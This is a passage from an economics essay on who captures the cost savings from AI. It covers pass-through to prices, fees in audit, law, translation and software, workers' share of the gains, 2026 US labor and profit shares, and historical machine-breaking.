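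The first estimate is weak evidence about whether AI-using firms pass on their savings. Building data centers raises demand for electricity, equipment and construction workers, which can push up prices throughout the economy even if every AI-using firm passes on all its savings. AI investment and inflation also both rose sharply after 2020, partly for unrelated reasons, so a statistical link between them doesn't show that one caused the other.

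The industry comparison contradicts Carreño more directly, but the results may differ because of their starting points. Suppose prices in exposed industries rise by 3% a year before late 2022 and 2% afterwards, while prices elsewhere rise by 8% and then 3%. Prices in exposed industries still rise more slowly after 2022, but the gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 1. A before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that AI raised inflation in those industries by 4 points. Using the years before the pandemic as the baseline would avoid this problem.

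In Europe, producer prices rose more slowly in industries that used more AI, according to a 2025 study by Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski, cited by Abo-Zaid. Swedroe, an investment writer, says the study drew on data about AI use in manufacturing and services in 2024. Findings differ by country, period and measure of AI, so even the direction of AI's effect on prices is uncertain.

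### How margins can rise while price growth slows

A firm can have both higher margins and slower price growth if it passes on only part of its cost saving. Suppose a firm sells a service for $100 that costs it $80. AI lowers the cost to $76.40, and the firm cuts its price to $98. The price falls by 2%, while the margin rises from 20% to about 22%. The firm passes on $2 of its $3.60 saving, so pass-through is about 0.56.

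These changes are close to the estimates for US industries and listed companies, but they don't show that firms pass on just over half of their AI savings. The price and margin estimates come from different firms and years, and neither clearly shows the effect of AI. The price estimate is also a difference per year, while the margin estimate is an average level after adoption.

Customers can benefit even when prices don't fall. If wages and rents would have raised the price to $105 but the firm charges $103, customers save $2. They may not notice, since they see only a price increase.

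The higher margins and the slower price growth may also belong to different firms. In the example with four firms, the first adoption lowered the market price. The adopter's margin rose from 23% of revenue to 58%, and its rivals' margins fell from 23% to 17%. A study that compared the adopter with its rivals afterwards would find a gap of 42 points, although the adopter's own margin had risen by only 35. Rice and Guerrini's comparison would overstate the adopters' gain in the same way if the companies in a pair compete with each other, because part of the gap would come from the fall in their rivals' margins.

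### What would measure pass-through directly?

None of these studies has data on both the marginal cost and the price of the same product, so none can calculate pass-through. Listed companies publish their margins but rarely the price and cost of each product. The industry accounts contain prices, but they don't record how much each industry spends on AI. Highfill and Samuels want official statistics on that spending and price indexes for AI that adjust for improvements in quality.

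The Italian survey shows that central banks can collect prices and link them to profits. The Bank of England is well placed to do the same because it runs the British part of Yotzov and colleagues' survey. That survey already asks executives about their prices, wages and use of AI, and the researchers can match the answers to company accounts. It could also ask when a firm began using AI and how much AI has changed the cost of its main product. Executives' cost estimates would be imprecise, but the researchers could check them against the accounts.

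Even with good data on costs and prices, researchers would need a change in costs that firms didn't choose, like the Indian tariff cuts. A cut in the price of AI could provide one. When Anthropic reduced the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, costs fell more for firms that used them heavily than for similar firms that hardly used them. Researchers could compare how the two groups' prices changed over the following months. They would need data on what customers paid, since list prices don't include the discounts that clients of audit and law firms negotiate. They would also have to check that service quality stayed the same.

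## Who keeps the savings in audit, law, translation and software?

Auditors, lawyers and translators mostly sell skilled working time, and AI reduces the time a job takes. How soon their clients benefit depends partly on how the contract sets the price.

### How the contract divides a saving

Suppose a law firm reviews a company's supply contracts in 10 hours and charges $500 an hour. Each hour costs the firm $300. AI then halves the time, which lowers the firm's cost from $3,000 to $1,500 if it can use the other five hours elsewhere or stop paying for them. (The example ignores the cost of the AI.)

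| | Client pays | Firm's profit | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5,000 | $2,000 | – |
| Hourly billing, rate still $500 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Hourly billing, rate raised to $700 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Fixed fee of $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $0 |
| New fee that splits the saving equally | $4,250 | $2,750 | $750 |

At the old hourly rate, the client gains $1,000 more than the firm saves, so pass-through is about 1.67. As the legal news site Above the Law points out, lawyers who bill for the hours they saved could face disciplinary action, so firms have to raise their rates or switch to flat fees. In this example, the firm needs a 40% higher rate to earn the same profit on the review.

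A busy firm can sell the five hours it saves to another client, so 10 hours of work still bring in $5,000, and clients get two reviews for the old price of one. A firm with no other work must still pay its staff, so it loses $500 on the review. Hourly billing therefore gives firms little reason to work faster when business is slow.

Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the whole $1,500 until the fee comes up for renewal. A client who demands fixed fees because of AI may gain nothing at first, unless the new fee already allows for the faster work.

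Some sellers charge by result. The software company Intercom charges 99 cents for each customer question that its support program resolves. If a human answer costs the client $4 and the program's answer costs the vendor 30 cents, both sides gain at any price in between and must bargain over the split. A client who can choose among several vendors will pay closer to 30 cents. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a result, since a customer who gives up and leaves can look much like one who got an answer.

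### KPMG and Grant Thornton

In 2025 KPMG International, the British body that coordinates KPMG's accounting firms worldwide, told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on its savings from AI. It threatened to find another auditor unless the fee fell significantly, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. KPMG International's accounts show that it paid $357,000 for the 2025 audit, down 14% from $416,000 for the previous one. It probably paid in pounds, so the exact percentage depends on exchange rates.

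KPMG also argued that its books were not very complicated and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, either of which could have justified a lower fee without AI. Grant Thornton's savings from AI also aren't public. If AI saved it $120,000, KPMG received about half of that, but if AI saved it $20,000, most of the fee cut came out of Grant Thornton's profit.

Grant Thornton declined to discuss the negotiations. It said that good audits "rely heavily on expert human judgment", that its fees cover both people and technology, and that pricing may change as those costs change. KPMG International, whose member firms may soon face the same demand from their own clients, said that AI also costs money to develop and run. It expects AI mainly to improve audit quality.

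The case shows that a well-informed buyer with a credible threat can get a lower fee quickly. KPMG knows roughly how many hours an audit takes and what AI can do, and unlike most companies, it can tell whether a cheaper audit is still a good one. A survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen in every European country but one. This suggests that KPMG's discount was unusual, but it doesn't prove that auditors kept their AI savings, because fees can also rise when companies grow or rules change. Balakrishnan (2026), in *KPMG pushed its own auditor for cheaper fees, citing AI*, concludes that the industry hasn't settled how to divide the savings.

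### Law firms' rates and profits

US law firms have raised their hourly rates quickly while adopting AI. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which covers 184 firms, found that rates rose 7.3% in 2025, more than twice as fast as inflation, and that the average firm's profit rose 13%. About 90% of spending on legal services was still billed by the hour. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) found that rates rose 7.0% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) reports record rate increases for the half-year.

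These figures are weak evidence that law firms are keeping AI savings. Rates began to far outpace inflation after 2022, when firms were catching up with rising prices, and new tariffs and regulations brought them a lot of extra work in 2025. Thomson Reuters found that firms' leaders don't use AI to justify higher rates and instead worry about justifying their current ones.

The savings may also still be small. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models* describes a system that cut the time a junior lawyer needed to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to a few minutes, but this was one task in high-volume litigation. The average firm billed 1.9% more hours in 2025 than the year before, and a Citi survey cited in Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay* found that firms were spending only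 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI.

Junior lawyers, known as associates, do much of the research and document review that AI speeds up most. Yet their average rate at the largest US firms has risen by 33% since 2023, to $798 an hour, compared with 29% for partners, according to figures in eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026). At that rate, associates must spend about 25% fewer hours on a task than in 2023 just to keep the client's bill for their work from rising. Firms may be making up for lost hours, or charging more because the remaining work is harder, but average rates can't show which.

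Even under hourly billing, a firm can keep some of the saving without raising its rate. Thomson Reuters reports that firms collect only about 86% of the value of associates' work and write off the rest. If AI first removes hours that clients weren't paying for, the firm saves time and the bill stays the same.

On average, clients spent less per hour of legal service in 2025 than in 2024, even though the typical firm raised its rates. They did this by moving work from the 100 largest firms, where the average lawyer's standard rate exceeds $1,000 an hour, to firms that charge around $600, which needn't have involved AI.

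Few clients saw savings from their law firms' use of AI in 2025. In a survey of in-house lawyers, Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* found that 59% had noticed no savings. Another 20% reported faster work and 13% fewer billable hours on some tasks, but only 7% had seen the total cost of a case or deal fall. Everlaw sells legal software, which gives it an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to understate the savings.

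The same survey suggests why clients weren't getting more. About 59% of respondents didn't know whether their law firms used generative AI on their work, and 80% neither encouraged nor required it. According to Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*, just under half thought savings might be missing because lawyers still have to check AI's output for errors. More than 40% said corporate clients hadn't yet asked for lower prices, though 61% said they were likely to push for changes.

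### Large clients start to ask for discounts

By the autumn of 2026, many large clients were asking law firms how much AI was saving them. eDiscovery Today reports that Goldman Sachs had asked and expected a share of the savings. Citigroup made firms answer the question when they bid for work. Morgan Stanley planned to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bidding by the end of the year and to pay through arrangements such as fixed fees. The bidding matters more than the fixed fee because it lets rival firms offer the client part of the saving before the price is set. Morgan Stanley's general counsel, Eric Grossman, thought the bank would pay less and that law firms could stay as profitable by handling more work, as the busy firm in the example does.

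British clients have made similar demands. In Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026), a lawyer at Lloyds Banking Group says the bank asks firms whether they use AI and what it saves. The catering company Compass complained in November that its legal costs on acquisitions hadn't fallen far enough, even though its law firms had invested heavily in AI. Colliander (2026) describes the same conflict in the Swedish article *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* ("Customers want an AI discount") and notes that firms' hourly rates are still rising.

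This evidence shows that prices are under pressure, but not yet that they have fallen. A buyer that can do the work itself is in a stronger position. Ford's general counsel told the Financial Times that the carmaker was hiring more lawyers and using outside firms less where AI made that cheaper. Ford then keeps the saving without negotiating, and law firms' rates won't reflect it.

Small clients have less influence. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not changed their pricing in response to AI, compared with 46% of the largest firms. Most of the lawyers in both small groups already used AI. Clio, which sells software to law firms, recommends that they charge flat fees to keep the value of faster work, the opposite of what Morgan Stanley wants.

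Flat fees are already common elsewhere. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026) puts them at 53% of legal matters in Britain and Ireland. Someone who pays a flat fee for a divorce or a house purchase has no contract renewal at which to negotiate, so only the next client can get a lower price, by comparing quotes. Such clients may gain more by using AI instead of a lawyer for simple questions. According to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026), 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question.

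### Translation

Translators usually charge by the word, so when software makes them faster, they keep the saving if their rates hold. Many have lost the saving because translation agencies run the text through a machine first and pay the translator a lower rate to correct the result. If the rate falls from 10 cents a word to 6, a translator who used to do 2,500 words a day has to correct about 4,170 to earn the same $250.

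In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer the survey, and the society's members include many literary translators, who aren't typical of the trade. Some loss of work and income is still plausible. In 2025, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that translator employment grew more slowly in parts of the US where people used Google Translate more.

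Agencies don't seem to have kept the whole saving either. RWS, a large British translation company, warned in April 2025 that its adjusted yearly profit before tax would fall to between £60 million and £70 million, from about £107 million. Lower prices were probably only one cause, but an agency that paid translators less and charged clients the same should have become more profitable. Some of the saving also goes to people who now use a free tool instead of hiring a translator.

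### Outsourced support and IT

The Swedish payments company Klarna used to rely heavily on outsourced support staff. In 2024 it introduced an AI assistant built with OpenAI, and it reported that its support cost per transaction fell from 32 cents to 19 cents between early 2023 and early 2025. Like Ford, it saved money by buying less from its old suppliers. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that its focus on cost had lowered quality. Part of the apparent saving had therefore come from providing worse service, and the company began recruiting people for support again.

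There is less evidence on IT services because suppliers rarely publish what each client pays. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reported in August that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the four largest accounting firms, which also sell consulting. Many outsourcing contracts run for several years, so successful demands may take a while to affect suppliers' revenue.

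### Business software

Several of the largest software vendors raised their list prices as they added AI. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its office software for businesses and raised the price of a standard plan from $12 to $14 a month per user. Firms that had been paying $20 extra for Gemini now paid $14 instead of $32, while firms that didn't want it paid 17% more. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, raised many of its prices by an average of 6% that August.

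These increases don't show that vendors are keeping a cost saving, because providing an assistant raises their marginal cost even if AI makes programming cheaper.

Companies can raise prices more easily when customers are inattentive. Microsoft raised the Australian price of its personal Office subscription by 45% when it added its Copilot assistant. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not properly informed roughly 2.7 million customers that they could keep their old plan at the old price. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds.

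Customers who build their own software with AI could limit these increases. Klarna, again the best-known example, stopped using Salesforce and moved its data into an internal system that, according to its chief executive, combined its own programs with other vendors' products. Many people took this as proof that AI could replace business software, but in March 2025 he explained that Klarna had not replaced Salesforce with an AI model, and he doubted that many companies would make the same move.

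The arithmetic supports him for ordinary office software. At $14 per employee per month, a company with 50 employees pays Google $8,400 a year. That is far less than a programmer's salary, and the company would also have to maintain and secure anything it built. A company that pays $2 million a year for a specialized system has much more reason to try building its own. It may also get a discount by threatening to do so, but the discount wouldn't appear in published list prices.

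### Which markets cut prices first?

| Market | Typical buyer | Switching | Judging quality | Entry | Prices so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Companies, often required by law to buy | Slow | Hard | Restricted by licences and reputation | Average fees rising, KPMG's fee cut 14% |
| Law | From households to banks | Easier for routine work | Hard without in-house lawyers | Restricted by licences | US hourly rates up about 7% a year |
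| Translation | Agencies and companies | Easy | Fairly easy for routine text | Open, with free substitutes | Lower rates for correcting machine output |
| Support and IT services | Mostly large companies | Possible when contracts end | Speed is easy to measure, helpfulness is harder | Fairly open | Demands for cuts, some buyers replacing suppliers |
| Business software | Companies of all sizes | Hard once staff and data depend on it | Easier after a trial | Easy to write a program, hard to win customers | Several large vendors' list prices up |

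The clearest early price cuts came where the buyer knew what the work cost and could easily go elsewhere. Translation agencies produce the first draft themselves, so they know how much work is left, and they can send that work to any of thousands of freelancers. KPMG had similar knowledge and could credibly threaten to leave.

Being a large buyer doesn't seem to be enough to secure the savings. Wall Street banks are among the largest buyers of legal services, and they were still asking for their share of the savings in September 2026, after three years of steep rate increases. Unlike most small buyers, large buyers do have the staff to compare bids or bring work in-house. New sellers also help buyers less when customers can't easily switch, as in business software.

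Other explanations remain possible because the markets are few and the evidence varies in quality. For example, demand for lawyers was unusually strong in these years, which would have kept their rates up even without AI. If the pattern holds, routine contract review should become cheaper well before major litigation does, because a company's own lawyers can do the review with AI and check it themselves.

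## Do workers get a share, and does AI explain record profits?

A firm that doesn't pass a saving on to its customers may still give part of it to its workers, as Ford did with the five-dollar day. Economists call it rent sharing when a firm with unusually high profits pays its workers more than they could earn elsewhere. So far, firms that use AI seem to have shared little. Most of the rise in the US profit share came before AI was widely used, although many people blame AI for today's record company profits.

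### Which workers share in a firm's gain?

Suppose an experienced reviewer at the tax firm could earn $80,000 elsewhere. If she left, recruitment, training and lost clients would cost the firm $20,000, so it would pay up to $100,000 to keep her. If the two sides split the difference, she earns $90,000. AI then doubles the number of returns she can check, so losing her would cost the firm $40,000. Splitting the difference now gives her $100,000. A colleague who prepares returns loses bargaining power even if he keeps his job, because a newcomer with the same software could replace him within days.

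Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, measured rent sharing with US tax records. They compared firms whose patent applications were initially allowed with similar firms whose applications were initially rejected. Patents that looked valuable in advance made firms more productive, and workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar the patents generated, in the form of higher earnings.

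Most of that money went to established staff. Workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application received about twice the average share. The gains went mainly to men and to the better-paid half of workers, and these groups also became less likely to leave. Starting pay for new recruits did not change. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms share rents with the workers who would cost the most to replace.

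A patent protects a product that existing staff know how to make, whereas automation can make those staff less necessary. This may be why pay responded less in the French robot study, where it rose only about a tenth as much as productivity.

Chatbot users seem to have received even less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. Their earnings did not change measurably, and the study ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Workers' own answers implied that 3% to 7% of the productivity gain had reached their pay. For someone who earns $60,000, the time saved is worth $1,800 a year, so the raise would be $54 to $126.

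Danish employers did not necessarily keep the other 93% or more. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and AI had created some new ones, such as checking whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework. An employer gains only if the other tasks are worth something. Pay may also respond too late for the surveys, which ended in 2024, to show it, because many Danish wages depend on collective agreements that run for two or three years.

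Later American evidence suggests that employers adjust hiring before pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while pay had hardly changed. This fits the account of rent sharing above, because beginners are the easiest workers to do without. But technology companies had also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and were cutting back anyway. In a speech titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) finds little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some that young people have more trouble entering certain occupations.

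### When the saving comes out of workers' pay

Part of a firm's saving can also be income that its workers used to receive, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour because a union once won high wages, and the people who do it could earn $20 elsewhere. The extra $10 is rent. A machine that does the work for $15 an hour saves the firm $15. But the worker who moves to a $20 job loses $10, so only $5 of the saving is new value, and the other $10 is a transfer from the worker to the firm.

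If the machine costs $25 an hour, the firm still has a reason to buy it, because doing so saves $5. The worker still loses $10, so the economy as a whole is $5 worse off. It spends $25 on work that a person could have done while giving up only $20 of output elsewhere.

Firms compare the cost of a machine with the wage they pay, not with what the worker could produce in another job. They therefore gain most by automating jobs with large rents, where the wage is well above what the worker could earn elsewhere. The power loom is an early example, if Allen is right that it was profitable only because hand weavers had become so expensive.

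Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the growth in pay inequality between groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of that effect. They also estimate that the inefficient choice of jobs to automate cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation over the period.

These figures depend on how much of the pay gap between similar workers is rent. Some jobs pay more because they are unpleasant or require a skill that surveys don't record, and a firm that automates such a job saves a real cost. The period studied also ends before generative AI. The argument still matters here because it changes how much surplus there is to divide. If the tax firm's preparers earn more than they could elsewhere, less than $20 of the saving on each return is new value. A lower price would not compensate the preparers, because what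 they had lost would go to clients.

### Labor and profit shares in 2026

US workers' share of income has fallen to a record low while profits have reached a record high, but articles on the subject often mix figures that measure different things.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026. A later release from the bureau puts the share at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both figures leave out government, nonprofits and farms. They include an estimate for the self-employed that assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

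International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different ratio, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. This ratio includes government employees but counts none of self-employed people's income as pay, so the difference between 52.7% and 49.6% doesn't measure a decline.

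Profits are also measured in several ways. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that companies' profits from current production rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter, at an annual rate, after rising $384.0 billion in the second. That would put them at about $4.9 trillion a year before tax. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax profits at 12.2% of GDP. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, gives 13.4% for the same quarter.

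The two after-tax figures appear to differ because Baker's series is adjusted in two ways. It excludes the gain a company makes when goods in its warehouse rise in price, and it replaces the depreciation that companies claim for tax with an estimate of how fast their equipment actually wears out. The adjusted series is a better guide to what companies earn by producing things.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
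|---|---|---|
| Labor share of nonfarm business output | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | 63.9% (early 2000) |
| Employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | At least half in every full year since 1929 |
| After-tax profits as a share of GDP, adjusted | 12.2% (third quarter of 2026) | 5.8% (2000) |
| After-tax profits as a share of GDP, unadjusted | 13.4% (third quarter of 2026) | Mostly 6–7% (1945–2003) |

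Profits have recently taken a large part of economic growth. Adjusted after-tax profits were $3.40 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. A year later, they were 12.2% of GDP, or about $4.03 trillion. The increase of roughly $0.6 trillion equals a third of GDP growth over the year, though revisions may change the 2025 figure.

### The decline began around 2001

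The main problem with the claim that AI caused these records is timing. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts labor's share at 63.9% in early 2000, based on an older edition of the official figures. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So at least 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were gone more than a decade before most firms had heard of generative AI.

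The same is true of profits. In Tully's unadjusted series, they averaged about 11% of GDP from 2010 to mid-2025, up from 6% or 7% for most of the postwar period. So about two thirds of the rise to 13.4% came before mid-2025. Phillips also quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital at nonfinancial companies was higher after the pandemic than before it.

AI could have caused at most the last few points, which are worth examining because profits have grown unusually fast since mid-2025.

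### What happened to pay, prices and productivity?

The formula that Crafts used for the Industrial Revolution also works here. Labor's share falls when hourly pay rises more slowly than the price of output and output per hour combined. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for all private business, including farms, were:

| | Change over the year |
|---|---|
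| Hourly pay and benefits | +3.5% |
| Output per hour | +2.1% |
| Price of output | +4.7% |

Pay would have had to rise by about 6.9% to keep labor's share constant. It rose by 3.5%, so the share fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about 3% of its value. Productivity grew at about its average rate since 1947. It would have grown faster if businesses had used AI to produce much more per hour and kept the gain. Labor's share would have fallen even without productivity growth, because businesses' prices rose faster than their workers' pay.

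Oil contributed heavily to this. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says oil-driven inflation wiped out workers' raises in the spring and summer (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Tully also mentions energy producers' windfall from the Iran war. Workers may recover some of what they lost to inflation as they negotiate new pay.

Daco also thinks the productivity gains behind today's profits largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of older automation, capital spending and more cautious hiring since the pandemic. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, similarly sees the recent productivity growth as a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, and much of that period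 came before firms used generative AI. This fits Çakır Melek and Miller's finding that AI use explains little of the acceleration.

The evidence for an AI effect is stronger for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. Their output per hour rose by 3.1% over the year, so labor cost per unit of output rose by only 0.4%, while profit per unit rose by 17.8%. By the third quarter, their output per hour was 5.0% higher than a year earlier, and labor cost per unit had fallen by 0.8%. Daco's argument may therefore soon no longer hold, even if it was right about the years up to mid-2026.

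### How much could savings from AI explain?

Executives' estimates of productivity gains give a rough upper limit on how much AI has reduced labor's share. Those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. If workers and customers had received none of this gain, labor's share would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points. Baslandze and colleagues' higher estimate, a 1.8% gain in 2025, would imply a fall of about 1 point, and their lower estimate, 0.6%, would imply a fall of 0.3 points.

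So even if owners kept all the savings at firms using AI, those savings could explain only a small part of the 11-point decline since 2000. They could explain a noticeable part of the fall since 2025 if the higher estimate is right, or if savings have grown much larger in 2026.

By contrast, the AI supplier Nvidia made $41.5 billion more operating profit in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier, or $166 billion more at an annual rate. After tax, that might be about a fifth of the $0.6 trillion national increase, though the comparison is loose because the dates differ slightly. Profit growth is even more concentrated among listed companies. In the Goldman Sachs forecast that Phillips reported in October, just ten stocks were expected to provide more than two thirds of the third-quarter growth in S&P 500 earnings.

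Part of this profit reflects when companies record their costs. Suppose a cloud provider buys chips for $100 million, and the chip maker earns a $67 million profit on them. The chip maker records that profit immediately, while the cloud provider spreads the $100 million over five years as depreciation. The purchase raises the two companies' combined profit by $47 million in the first year, even if the chips have earned nothing. It lowers their combined profit by $20 million in each of the next four years, unless customers pay for what the chips produce.

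An investment boom can raise national profits before automation saves companies any money. AI probably explains a good part of the growth in profits since mid-2025, but mostly because companies are buying AI equipment at high prices. The national figures show little sign so far that firms using AI are keeping large savings rather than passing them on to customers.

### Other explanations for the long decline

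Profits have also risen sharply in industries that sell no AI. Baker compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2019. GDP grew by 53.5% over that period, before adjusting for inflation.

| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Retail | 111% |
| Food processing | 48% |

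AI may have contributed a lot to profit growth in computers and information, but it can't explain much of the growth in oil or drugs. The percentages don't show how much each industry added to total profits, since an industry with tiny profits in 2019 could grow by 590% and still add little.

Baker blames greater concentration, weaker unions, longer and stronger patents and copyrights, and lower corporate taxes. The tax explanation applies only to some of the records. Congress's 2017 cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% directly raised after-tax profits but did not by itself change labor's share of output. GDN Online also blames the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the published decline to the way statisticians estimated the earnings of the self-employed. They considered offshoring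 the leading explanation for the rest.

*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) goes further and attributes the whole long-run decline in labor's share to an accounting change. US statisticians used to treat a company's spending on software and research as a running cost. They now count it as investment, which adds to measured output, and they assign the extra income to capital. The result depends on assigning all of that income to owners, but some of it may belong to programmers and researchers who accept shares instead of salary.

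The fall in labor's share, like Engels' pause, had several causes, and older automation belongs among them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply that robots and factory software replaced many well-paid workers before 2016. People who blame "technology" for labor's lower share may therefore be partly right, even if generative AI had almost nothing to do with it.

### Who owns the shares?

Whatever its cause, a rise in profits benefits people roughly in proportion to the shares they own. Barr, citing the Federal Reserve's household accounts, reports that the poorer half of US households hold less than 3% of all wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59%. The same accounts show that share ownership is more concentrated. In recent years the richest tenth have held close to 90% of the shares and investment funds that households own outside workplace pensions, and the poorer half about 1%.

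In the Fed's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of families owned some shares, often through a retirement account. Workplace pensions also spread ownership more widely than the 90% figure suggests. But a family with $10,000 in a retirement account receives very little when profits rise.

An invented economy of 100 households illustrates the difference this makes during the transition. Together they spend $8 million a year, and AI lowers the cost of everything they buy by 2%, or $160,000. The richest ten households own 88% of all shares, the next forty own 11% and the poorest fifty own 1%. The table shows each household's yearly gain, ignoring taxes and lost jobs.

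| Household | Yearly spending | Prices fall by the full saving | Prices fall by half of it | Owners keep it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the poorer half | $60,000 | $1,200 | $616 | $32 |
| In the next 40% | $75,000 | $1,500 | $970 | $440 |
| In the richest tenth | $200,000 | $4,000 | $9,040 | $14,080 |

A household in the poorer half that earns $60,000 in wages and spends all of it would gain $32 a year from its few shares while prices stay where they were, and $1,200 a year once competition has lowered them. If that takes five years, the household permanently loses $5,840 to the delay.

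To make up the difference, the household would need a raise of about 1.9% on top of its usual raises. The Danish chatbot users' share of their own productivity gain was worth only 0.1% to 0.2% of their pay. If one of the earners loses a job to automation, the household loses far more than any amount in the table, and lower prices will not make up for it.

Share prices can widen the gap further, because they rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. People who already own shares gain the value of years of expected profit at once. A younger household that starts saving for retirement afterwards has to buy shares at the higher price. If competition erodes the profits sooner than investors expect, that household pays less for goods and services but loses part of its savings.

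## Does keeping the savings provoke a political backlash?

In the example of 100 households, a family in the poorer half lost $5,840 because prices took five years to fall. The family would probably never notice, since no bill shows what a firm could have charged. People do notice layoffs and news of record profits. The argument that this will turn voters against AI has four steps:

1. Automation costs particular people their jobs, or part of their pay, soon after firms adopt it.
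2. Lower prices come later, and each customer gains only a little.
3. In the meantime, voters see owners making large profits.
4. Voters blame the technology or its owners and act against them.

If keeping the savings provokes a backlash, faster price cuts should reduce hostility to AI. But job losses could anger people even if prices fell at once and owners made no extra profit. Evidence that automation causes unrest therefore doesn't show that keeping the savings does.

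### Large losses for a few people, small gains for many

If the tax firm's $2 million annual saving comes entirely from wages, it equals 40 jobs paying $50,000 a year. Passing on the whole saving would give each client $20 a year. The 40 former employees have a strong reason to join a protest or change their vote, and the clients have almost none. This imbalance exists even if the firm cuts its price immediately.

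So far, few people can say they lost a job to AI. Employment has fallen among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, but Barr found little sign of losses across the economy. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, a newsletter from a nonprofit that surveys opinion about companies, cites a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers name AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. Some may not know why their employer chose them. Still, much of today's hostility to AI must come from people who expect job losses or object to it for other reasons.

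### Machine breakers in 1811 and 1830

From 1811 to 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Their complaints differed by trade. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked frames that did the same job. Nottinghamshire knitters used a kind of frame that was already two centuries old, and they broke frames belonging to employers who cut pay or made shoddy stockings. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms.

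Slow price cuts don't explain the attacks in the cotton trade. By Harley's figures, the gap between the price of yarn and the price of raw cotton had already fallen by more than 90% since the 1780s. Food was expensive in 1811 and 1812, and war had disrupted exports, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about machines.

Economists know more about the Captain Swing riots, in which farm laborers burned barns, sent threatening letters and smashed threshing machines. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes a count of 3,000 riots between the summer of 1830 and the summer of 1832. Threshing grain had been the main winter work in the countryside, and a machine could do in weeks what had taken months by hand.

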